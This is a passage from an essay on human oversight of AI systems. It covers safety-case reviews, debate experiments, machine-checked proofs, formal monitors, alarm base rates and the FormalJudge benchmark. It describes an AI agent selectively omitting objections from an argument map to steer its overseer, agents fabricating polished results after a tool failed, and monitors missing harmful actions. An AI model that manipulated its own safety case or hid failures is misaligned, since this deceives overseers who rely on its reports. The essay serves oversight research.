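Most experiments with argument maps have been about teaching students to think critically. The baseline is a modest average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations across all methods of teaching critical thinking, according to a meta-analysis summarised by Clearing House Unterricht (2023). According to the review chapter *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, the largest improvements came mainly from courses built around computer-based argument mapping.

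It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the maps. Tim van Gelder, who helped develop the best-known mapping course, at Melbourne, conceded in a 2006 post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, that outside attempts to test the method usually got worse results. He attributed this to their leaving out the most important ingredient, a great deal of practice. If he is right, much of the benefit may come from the practice. Weak study designs make it harder to separate the two. Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, found that students improved over four days, but they tested a single group three times, with no control group.

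An overseer who opens an agent's map for the first time has not had the months of practice that students in these courses had. The courses also taught people to draw maps and analyse arguments. They did not measure whether a map helps someone reject a wrong answer from an AI system, so they provide little evidence about false acceptance.

### What reviewers notice

There is even less evidence about safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their own team look for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. One case argued, in nine pages of GSN, that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. One reviewer recorded 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same. Much of the disagreement arose because one reviewer stopped noting an error that kept recurring. However, each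 also found two ambiguous passages, and they were not the same ones.

They agreed about another case, which argued that European airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both noticed that it ignored aircraft crossing between regions. The shop's strategy has the same fault. It argues about card refunds and store credit separately, so it misses a customer who collects $60 from each, even though every box in the diagram looks well supported.

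Nobody planted the fallacies in these cases, so the study can't show how many both reviewers missed or provide a false acceptance rate. Two reviewers would be too few to estimate that rate anyway. There are reasons to expect a high rate under ordinary conditions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that reviewers often have to extract the argument from the documents, which can lead them to check the presentation and neglect the content. The case's writers may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

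A more thorough review is possible but slow. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four person-months on a case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case can be compressed into three lines:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its situation.
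- The model lacks at least one of these.
- So the model can't cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, so the reviewers challenged the content. They looked for severe harm that required no stealth, and found the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls. These examples count against DeepMind's top claim, which is worded to cover any severe harm. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim in much of the accompanying text, which is about harm through scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers don't share), because neither accident involved scheming.

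The reviewers also found that the case never defined "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition. They rightly praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, since a reader can challenge a premise much more easily when it has its own box.

### Building a case for safety

The oldest complaint about safety cases is that their authors know the conclusion before they start. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) was the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the aircraft's safety case took almost four years and over £400,000 to produce, but the inquiry found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

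Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has applied the criticism to safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies: people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises but accept this one as credible. AI companies are exposed to this bias too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer might test a model's hacking skills on tasks unlikely to bring out its dangerous abilities.

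Drawing the argument as a diagram does not obviously make the bias worse. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, refers to "some evidence" that GSN encourages the bias. But the reason it gives is that the analyst sets out to show the system is safe, which would apply equally to a prose report. Nimrod shows that an expensive safety case can be worthless, but not whether another format would have done better.

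Defenders reply that the format can make room for doubt. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to record defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or step might fail, and then either show that each one is mistaken or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Authors can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe. Bloomfield and Rushby value external reviewers too, but note that they usually arrive near the end. In the DeepMind review, outsiders wrote three countercases.

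These are sensible precautions, and the DeepMind review shows that they can expose real gaps. But one review without a comparison group can't show how many bad systems they would stop. A list of defeaters can also leave out important objections if the search for them wasn't thorough. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that AI wrote for two industrial safety cases, for a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers had graded the parts of each defeater as absent, generic or specific. Such grades can help separate specific objections from vague ones, but they can't reveal objections that the AI never raised.

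### Paying an opponent to object

In structured debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and raise objections to each other's arguments. A judge then decides between them. If one side leaves something out, the other has a reason to mention it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and ten scientific topics that few of them knew about. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and answered the participant's questions.

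| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would score. Afterwards it was about nine points ahead of the other group, but more than two in five of its judgements were still wrong. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing, so an organisation with several overseers would do better to collect their verdicts separately.

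An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. People judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 percentage points more accurate after a debate and 1.3 points less accurate after hearing one adviser. Persuasive prose seems less dangerous when a rival can answer it.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is riskier. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite significant. Debate may also help less when the overseen system is much more capable than its overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

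The participants read these debates as ordinary text, so the results support having an opponent but don't show whether drawing the argument as a map helps. The opponent also must not share the error it is meant to catch, and two copies of one model may misread "refund" in the same way.

### The missing objection

In Dung's scheme, an argument that nothing attacks always stands. Whoever chooses the objections can therefore choose the verdict, and no later calculation will reveal that they did. The refund agent can do this by leaving out only *D*, the argument that the limit applies to the whole order. The map then shows an objection, *B*, and a reply, *C*, so it looks as if someone has already tested it.

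An author can mislead by adding material as well as by leaving it out. They can include several weak objections and rebut them all, or attach a strong objection to a minor sub-claim, where the main conclusion stands even if the objection succeeds. They can also hide a weak step among irrelevant boxes, which Greenwell and colleagues list as the verbose argument. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception, so they dropped the fallacies that depend on it. That assumption is unsafe when an AI system writes the case for its own release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, even without deception, AI-generated documents may look coherent without giving anyone a real understanding of the system.

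A missing objection leaves no gap in a diagram, so the overseer needs something to compare the diagram with. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders independently work out how a system could cause harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. The refund manager can do this in five minutes by writing down what would make the payments wrong, such as the total, store credit, or an earlier refund for the same complaint, and then opening the agent's map to look for each item. This catches objections that the manager can think of. If only the agent knows that the customer has a second account, the manager will find out only by searching the shop's records without the agent's help.

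## Whether a verdict without explanation is understanding

An argument map at least shows the manager reasons that can be disputed, while a proof checker may show only a green tick. Suppose the tick means that Lean has accepted a proof that the shop's card program never refunds more than the customer paid on an order. The manager can rely on that for every future order, but the tick doesn't show why the agent keeps offering second refunds, or how to change the program when the shop starts selling gift cards. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much such a verdict is worth.

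### How a theorem earns belief

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the classic argument against relying on verdicts. It criticizes program verification, the effort to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Supporters of verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo and colleagues replied that they had misunderstood mathematics, because mathematicians don't get their confidence from long chains of formal logic.

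On their account, a proof is a message. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues and reconsiders it if they find it dull or unconvincing. If they like it, the mathematician circulates a draft, referees examine it and a journal publishes it. Readers then restate the proof in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Each stage gives somebody a chance to find a mistake, and a theorem that passes every stage becomes established.

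A proof can be weaker evidence than it looks, because experts can miss its errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. In the 1970s an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's.

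De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read a program's verification this way, because verifications are long, shallow and tedious. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows the program is formally correct, but not the limits within which it will work or what happens beyond them. They also worried that people who believe a system can't fail will leave out its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for errors because they expected programmers to verify everything they wrote in it.

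De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that the verifier would never pass a real program. Con-leche, the Lean kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness, is one. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later complained that it compared sensible engineering without verification to a view of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held. The Kempe example supports both sides. Readers missed the flaw for eleven years, and a kernel would have rejected the faulty step at once, but only if somebody could have written the proof in a formal language.

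Their point about specifications has held up better. Somebody has to turn an informal requirement into a formal program, and that step can't itself be formal. People keep finding misformalizations in Lean, as we would expect from this argument.

### A single bit

In November 2026, two of the three returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written papers the month before. Their main complaint is that an AI system can now produce a mathematical argument for almost nothing, but people still need a long time to understand one and decide whether it matters. A company that publishes hundreds of papers at once is in effect asking mathematicians to drop their own research and sort through them.

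They also doubt that a machine check settles as much as it seems to, because somebody has to get the definitions right. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2,

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. A proof assistant would have rejected a proof for all solids, but deciding which solids were worth a theorem was a different kind of work.

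DeMillo and Lipton then suppose that the definitions and the checker are both perfect, and ask what use the result is if nobody can read the proof. They say a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified.

If anything, that figure is generous. When a reader expects a check to pass with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

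bits of information. This is one bit if *p* is 50%, but only 0.08 bits if *p* is 99%. The value of a bit is a separate matter, though, because it depends on what somebody can do with it. A bit that decides whether $60 leaves the shop is worth up to $60.

DeMillo and Lipton use the Riemann hypothesis, which they treat as still open, to show that a great idea matters more than a calculation. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude the same month.

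### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the values of *s* at which the zeta function ζ(*s*), which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below any given point can differ from the number mathematicians expect (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and of its generalization to a family of related functions. He published a brief and a Lean proof, but no paper. He considered the AI-generated draft in ordinary mathematical prose "slop" and thought it wrong to dump it on other mathematicians, according to Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*.

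Other people soon produced more versions, which Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes:

| Version | Length | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's brief | 4 pages | Describes the result |
| Unpublished draft in prose | About 250,000 pages | None so far |
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines in 175,187 files | Lets anyone check that the theorem holds |
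| Rubinstein's working guide | 265 pages | Explains the route, but leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved |
| Shortened Lean proof | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Proves the same theorems in far less code |

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day after the announcement and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The formal statement was already in Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. In ordinary notation it is:

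If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

A number theorist can read that in a minute, although ζ depends on further definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that the proof's conclusion matched the library's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

De Millo and colleagues had written that no community could develop around verifications, because nobody would want to read anyone else's. Here a community formed within a day, and its members established that there were no errors of the kinds they were looking for, without reading the proof. They could assure a student that the hypothesis is true and still be unable to explain why.

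On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalization, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Although a person could read Masullo's draft, the code was a better guide to whether the hypothesis was true.

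The answer also has immediate uses. Mathematicians had proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without the condition. DeMillo and Lipton object that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing such conditions. Perhaps nobody does, but people who rely on one of the theorems will care. For example, DeMillo and colleagues described Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which tries a number *n* against other numbers chosen at random and leaves a tiny chance that a number that isn't prime will pass. Number theorists already knew that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, every *n* that isn't prime fails against at least one number below 2(ln *n*)². Trying all of these removes the chance of error, and for a 100-digit number there are at most about 106,000, which a computer can easily handle. A programmer can use this test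 without having read any of Alpöge's proof.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, not just easy to use, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, discuss them and build on them. They think this matters for knowledge as well as teaching, because proofs are special in giving people grounds for belief that don't depend on anybody's word. Readers who doubt a theorem can, in principle, check the argument for themselves.

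Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his own standard, he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman is right about a manager who reads "checked in Lean" in somebody else's report. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can test it. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat his checks. Someone who runs them no longer depends on Alpöge's word or Rubinstein's, although they still depend on the software. They don't learn why the theorem holds, however. Rerunning a check therefore reduces the need for trust much more than it makes the result intelligible.

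The demand for intelligibility has wide support. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It came three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which others simplified and taught until they reached textbooks. Students also learned to do research by working on problems. If machines supply the solutions, a solution is no longer evidence that anyone has learned anything.

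In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. That number was already a poor proxy for understanding before AI companies adopted it.

### The case for reliable results

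The other reply, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that mathematicians have always understood selectively and routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. A machine-checked theorem adds to the results mathematicians can build on, and they remain free to study the ones that interest them.

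Outside mathematics, people rely on things they can't explain all the time. Nguyen mentions satellite navigation, which gives a position to someone who knows nothing about longitude. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, cites neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, although nobody can read a chess insight in their numbers. De Millo and colleagues note that programmers used the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm for years because it worked better than the original version, though nobody could yet prove why. Reliability is valuable in itself to a pilot or a patient, and a good explanation of an unreliable system can't replace it.

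Cutts compares the change to astronomy. Mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and AI now separates the two roles. The comparison fits a proof checker quite well. An astronomer understands how a telescope forms an image without following every ray of light, and a person can understand the kernel's rules without following 17 million lines. The comparison fits a chess network less well, because confidence in the network comes only from its record, which may not carry over to unfamiliar positions. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof. An overseer who accepts a Lean verdict is therefore trusting something much better understood than the AI system that wrote the proof.

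Understanding can also come after the verdict. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Once people know that a proof exists, they know where to look and don't spend years trying to prove the opposite.

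Understanding the Riemann proof is taking longer. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in less than a hundredth of the original length. Cutts estimates that reading the original would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. At the same speed, the more readable edition would take about 60. That edition is still code, and reading it once would not be enough to understand it. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

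Nguyen and the medallists agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept the theorem and the value of understanding it, but they disagree about whether people will still do the slow work of explanation once a machine has the answer. The simpler proofs from October are encouraging, but they concern one result that many experts cared about. Hardly anyone will volunteer to explain the ten-thousandth theorem, or the proof about the shop's card program.

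### Does understanding need words?

There are options besides unreadable code and readable prose. Friedman's essay "Proofs and Prompts" borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and that failure, more than the sentence stating the claim, seems to convince them.

Brain-imaging studies suggest that this is common. For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova and colleagues scanned 24 people as they read short programs in Python and 19 as they read programs in ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. Participants worked out what the programs would do, and also solved similar problems written as sentences. The researchers had already located each person's language network, which responds more to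 sentences than to strings of made-up words, and "multiple demand" network, which works harder during many kinds of difficult task.

Code produced a strong response in the multiple demand system. The language system responded much less to code than to the sentence problems, weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. Its response did not clearly differ between Python programs with English variable names and those with Japanese ones.

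Amalric and Dehaene found a similar separation for mathematics in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016). Fifteen professional mathematicians and 15 other academics heard statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge, and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used brain areas that also respond to numbers. They largely did not use the usual language areas, which were active when they thought about general knowledge.

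Activity in a brain area during a task doesn't prove that the task needs that area, so injuries provide stronger evidence. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed both kinds of evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) and concluded that language mainly carries thoughts from one person to another. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic and reason about causes. Other people speak fluently but reason badly.

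This supports the idea that an overseer could understand a formula, a program or a chart without first turning it into sentences. The tasks were short, though, and the participants had learned to program or do mathematics partly through language. Amalric and Dehaene also gave their mathematicians every problem as a spoken sentence. None of the participants had to judge whether a program did what somebody else wanted, which is the overseer's job. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right that language is for communication, language will be hardest to replace when the manager has to learn what the shop's owner meant or explain a decision to the next manager.

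The studies do not support relying on a verdict without an explanation. Such a verdict gives a person nothing to understand, unlike a program, which a person can understand without words.

### The words inside formal text

Formal text also contains more natural language than it appears to. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that researchers would call part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood something. He suggested using a meaningless label such as G0034 instead and seeing whether the program still seemed to understand.

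An engineer at the shop might write this definition in Lean:

```
def Compliant (P : Nat) (refunds : List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ r ∈ refunds, r ≤ P
```

Lean will then accept a proof of `Compliant 100 [60, 60]`, and a manager who sees a green tick beside the word "Compliant" may well think the matter settled. McDermott's remedy gives:

```
def G0034 (a : Nat) (b : List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ c ∈ b, c ≤ a
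```

Now the reader has to work out that the definition means every number in a list is at most *a*. Nothing adds the numbers up, so this is the limit on each payment. The kernel treats the two versions identically, so the first can mislead only people and AI models that read code.

Japanese variable names made no clear difference to the language system while people traced a program's output, but this does not settle how serious the problem is, because tracing requires attention to every line. A manager who only wants to know what a theorem is about will probably look at its name. An AI system that chooses the names could therefore mislead the manager even if every formula it writes is true.

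Removing the names would not work either, because nothing in the second version connects the list to money, customers or the shop. It could equally well describe the heights of children on a fairground ride. The names link the formula to the world, so somebody has to confirm in ordinary language that `refunds` contains every refund. A sensible compromise is to read a definition twice, once without its names to see what it requires and once with them to see what it is supposed to cover. The check on the Riemann proof guarded against a misleading name by comparing the theorem with a definition that experts had already examined, rather than relying on the label `RiemannHypothesis`.

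### Knowing that and knowing what next

The two sides of the dispute over AI mathematics are often talking about people with different needs. A programmer who tests whether numbers are prime needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis holds, while a mathematician who wants to work on a related problem needs to know which idea made the proof work and where it would break down.

Oversight involves both needs, usually at different times. When the manager decides whether one payment may go out under a settled rule, a reliable verdict is enough, and the manager would gain little from knowing how the proof works. The verdict is also better than a persuasive explanation, because people often accept wrong answers that come with convincing arguments.

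That changes if the shop starts refunding the difference when a price falls after a sale. Suppose a customer pays $100, gets $20 back after a price drop, and then returns the item. The $20 could count as a refund towards the limit, or it could lower *P* to $80 and not count towards the limit. Either treatment allows another $80, but a program that combines them, by lowering *P* and also counting the $20, allows only $60. The engineer can't determine from the old theorem which treatment the shop wants. Someone has to know what the limit was for and which assumptions about *P* the proof relied on.

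A failed check also needs an explanation, because "not verified" may mean that the program is unsafe, that the proof has a gap or that the definition is wrong, and each calls for a different repair. The manager also can't use the number of passed checks to decide whether to give the agent more authority, since they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify. The AI Act's requirement that overseers understand a system's capacities and limits is hard to meet with verdicts alone.

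Not everyone involved needs this understanding. Mathematicians use theorems that only a few specialists have studied, and a shop can rely on an engineer who knows how its payment program works. But there has to be such an engineer, and they have to hear about a policy change before it takes effect. Otherwise the program may pass every check while still enforcing the old policy.

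## Which oversight tasks can avoid translation

Once the shop has settled its refund limit, its payment program can block an overpayment without anybody reading a word. No program can decide in the same way whether the shop should start giving refunds after a price drop. An overseer can do without natural language, after somebody has set the task up, if four conditions hold:

1. The terms are fixed. People have already settled what the requirement means and have good reason to trust the definitions.
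2. A machine can check the requirement.
3. The formal model is complete, so everything that matters to the decision appears in the data and definitions that the machine uses.
4. The decision is yes or no, and the overseer doesn't have to repair, explain or choose anything.

If any of these conditions fails, oversight usually needs language again. If the shop hasn't decided whether "refund" means one payment or the total, someone has to ask. If no machine can establish that the payment program stays within the limit, the manager has to rely on someone's argument that it does. If the model leaves out store credit, the check can pass while a customer collects another $60, and a person who knows about store credit has to point this out. If the manager could also offer a replacement or a partial refund, a passed check doesn't help the manager choose among the options.

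A task can also stop meeting the conditions, for instance if refunds after a price drop unsettle what "the amount paid" means.

### Eight tasks

| Task | Fixed terms | Machine check | Complete model | Yes-or-no decision | Where language remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof of an already stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nowhere, if only the truth of the theorem matters |
| Enforcing a spending or access limit | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Exceptions and changes to the limit |
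| Catching software regressions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | Deciding whether a change was deliberate |
| Responding to numeric alarms | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Investigating the alarm |
| Comparing behaviours by eye | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Telling people what to look for |
| Choosing goals | No | No | No | No | Almost everywhere |
| Judging intent | No | No | No | Rarely | Forming and testing explanations |
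| Assessing open-ended research | No | Partly | No | No | Deciding what the results mean and whether they matter |

A regression test checks whether a change to a program has broken something that used to work, by comparing the new version's output with the old version's. The old output serves as the requirement, so nobody has to put it into words. If the old program refused a second $60 refund on a $100 order, the new one must refuse it too. This avoids a translation step, but it also preserves old mistakes. A program that has always checked each refund separately, and so allows the second one, will pass its regression tests until an engineer corrects it. The tests will then fail, and somebody has to record that the change was deliberate.

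Access limits are easy to enforce but harder to choose. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, who co-founded a company that translates requirements into formal language, suggests using formal monitors to check an AI system's actions against detailed permissions. Checking whether a file is on a permitted list is simple. But von Hippel points out in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* that harmless-looking tools can combine into abilities nobody meant to grant. For example, if the refund agent may read orders and email customers, it could send one customer's address to another using only permitted actions. Von Hippel wants to use AI provers to find out when a set of permissions crosses a threshold, such as letting agents communicate covertly. No algorithm can answer such questions in every case, but one may answer many of those that come up.

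The four conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since human perception can take the place of the machine check. No machine checks whether a backflip looks right, but a person can watch two clips and choose the better one without reading anything at that moment. The people who judged the simulated robots had still read a short description of the task first.

The last three tasks fail nearly every condition. Miranda, who wants software to check the answers, thinks knowing what we want may be the part we can't hand over. Intent is hard to identify because the ledger shows $120 whether the agent misread the policy or was trying to get a good rating from the customer, and the two problems need different fixes. The manager can test either explanation by rerunning the agent under changed conditions, but somebody has to think of the explanation first. In research, a machine can check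 a proof or rerun an experiment, but neither result shows whether the question was worth asking.

### A hundred harmful actions in a million

A numeric alarm seems to need very little reading. A monitor gives each action a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 1% of the others:

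- real alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total: 10,089

The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. Ten harmful actions raise no alarm at all.

Even when an alarm goes off, the action was probably harmless. To find the 90 harmful actions among the flagged ones, an overseer has to investigate every alarm through another interface, such as a ledger, a recording or the agent's own explanation. At five minutes per alarm, that takes about 840 hours.

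The investigation also adds the errors of whatever interface the overseer uses. The refund manager from earlier wrongly approved a quarter of the bad refunds and rejected 5% of the sound ones. With the same error rates here, the manager would stop about 68 of the 100 harmful actions and block about 500 harmless ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time.

If a second monitor has the same error rates and examines only the actions that the first one flagged, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Investigating the remaining 181 alarms takes about 15 hours, but the second monitor misses nine more harmful actions. As with two proof checkers, this works only if the monitors make unrelated mistakes.

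None of this applies to an alarm that directly measures whether a rule has been broken. If the running total on an order passes the price, the order has broken the limit, and nobody needs to investigate further. The problem arises when the number is only a sign of what the overseer cares about. Even then, a machine can act on a doubtful alarm if the action is easy to undo, such as holding a refund for a day. But 9,999 false alarms would leave 9,999 customers waiting for their money, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

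### FormalJudge

Most of what an agent does doesn't come with a number that settles the matter. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to extend formal checking to such cases by dividing the work between a language model and a solver. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request down into small facts to check.
2. Ordinary software reads the facts that appear as structured data, such as prices. A language model answers questions about the rest, seeing only the relevant part of the record.
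3. The system writes rules about these facts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.
4. Z3, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together, produces the verdict.

In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay from March 15. The system extracts the total cost, the budget, the two dates and the fact that there is a flight. It then checks two rules:

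- total ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- flight → check-in ≥ arrival: March 15 ≥ March 16, which is false

Both rules have to hold, so the solver rejects the booking. The rejection is correct, but the second rule doesn't match the user's request. "Must start on arrival day" requires the two dates to be equal, but the formula also allows any later date. A hotel booking from March 20 would pass and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. Even a toy example meant to illustrate the method contains a formalization error that the solver cannot detect.

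The system did do better than a language model that judged the whole record at once. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, these are the average accuracies across seven agent models:

| Benchmark | What the judge had to detect | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken user requirements in deliveries and bookings | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
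| Deceivers | Invented results after a tool failed | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy here means agreement with reference labels. The labels came largely from AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute figures.

The most striking result is for deception, and one case shows how the system reaches it. An agent had to write a memo about the ethical dilemmas in a briefing. The tool for opening the briefing returned an error, but the agent wrote a polished memo anyway. The model judging alone classified this as honest. FormalJudge checked whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had produced a substantial answer, and whether it had told the user about any problem. The answers were yes, yes and no, a combination that a rule classifies as deceptive.

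The researchers had labelled the runs by nearly the same rule. They deliberately broke the tools and counted a run as deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. The high score therefore shows that a model can answer small questions reliably once people have supplied the right definition of deception. Finding the right definition for a new kind of misconduct would be harder.

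It is also unclear how much the solver contributes. In the memo case, the three answers were already filled in, and a line of ordinary code could have combined them just as reliably. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python scripts can't replace formal proofs because a script checks only particular executions, but FormalJudge also checked one execution in this case. The main results don't include a comparison with ordinary code combining the same small facts. I suspect most of the gain comes from asking the questions separately.

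Dividing the judgement into small questions also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The deception check uses 15 facts. If a model got each one right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). Many errors wouldn't change the verdict, since a single rule uses only a few of the facts.

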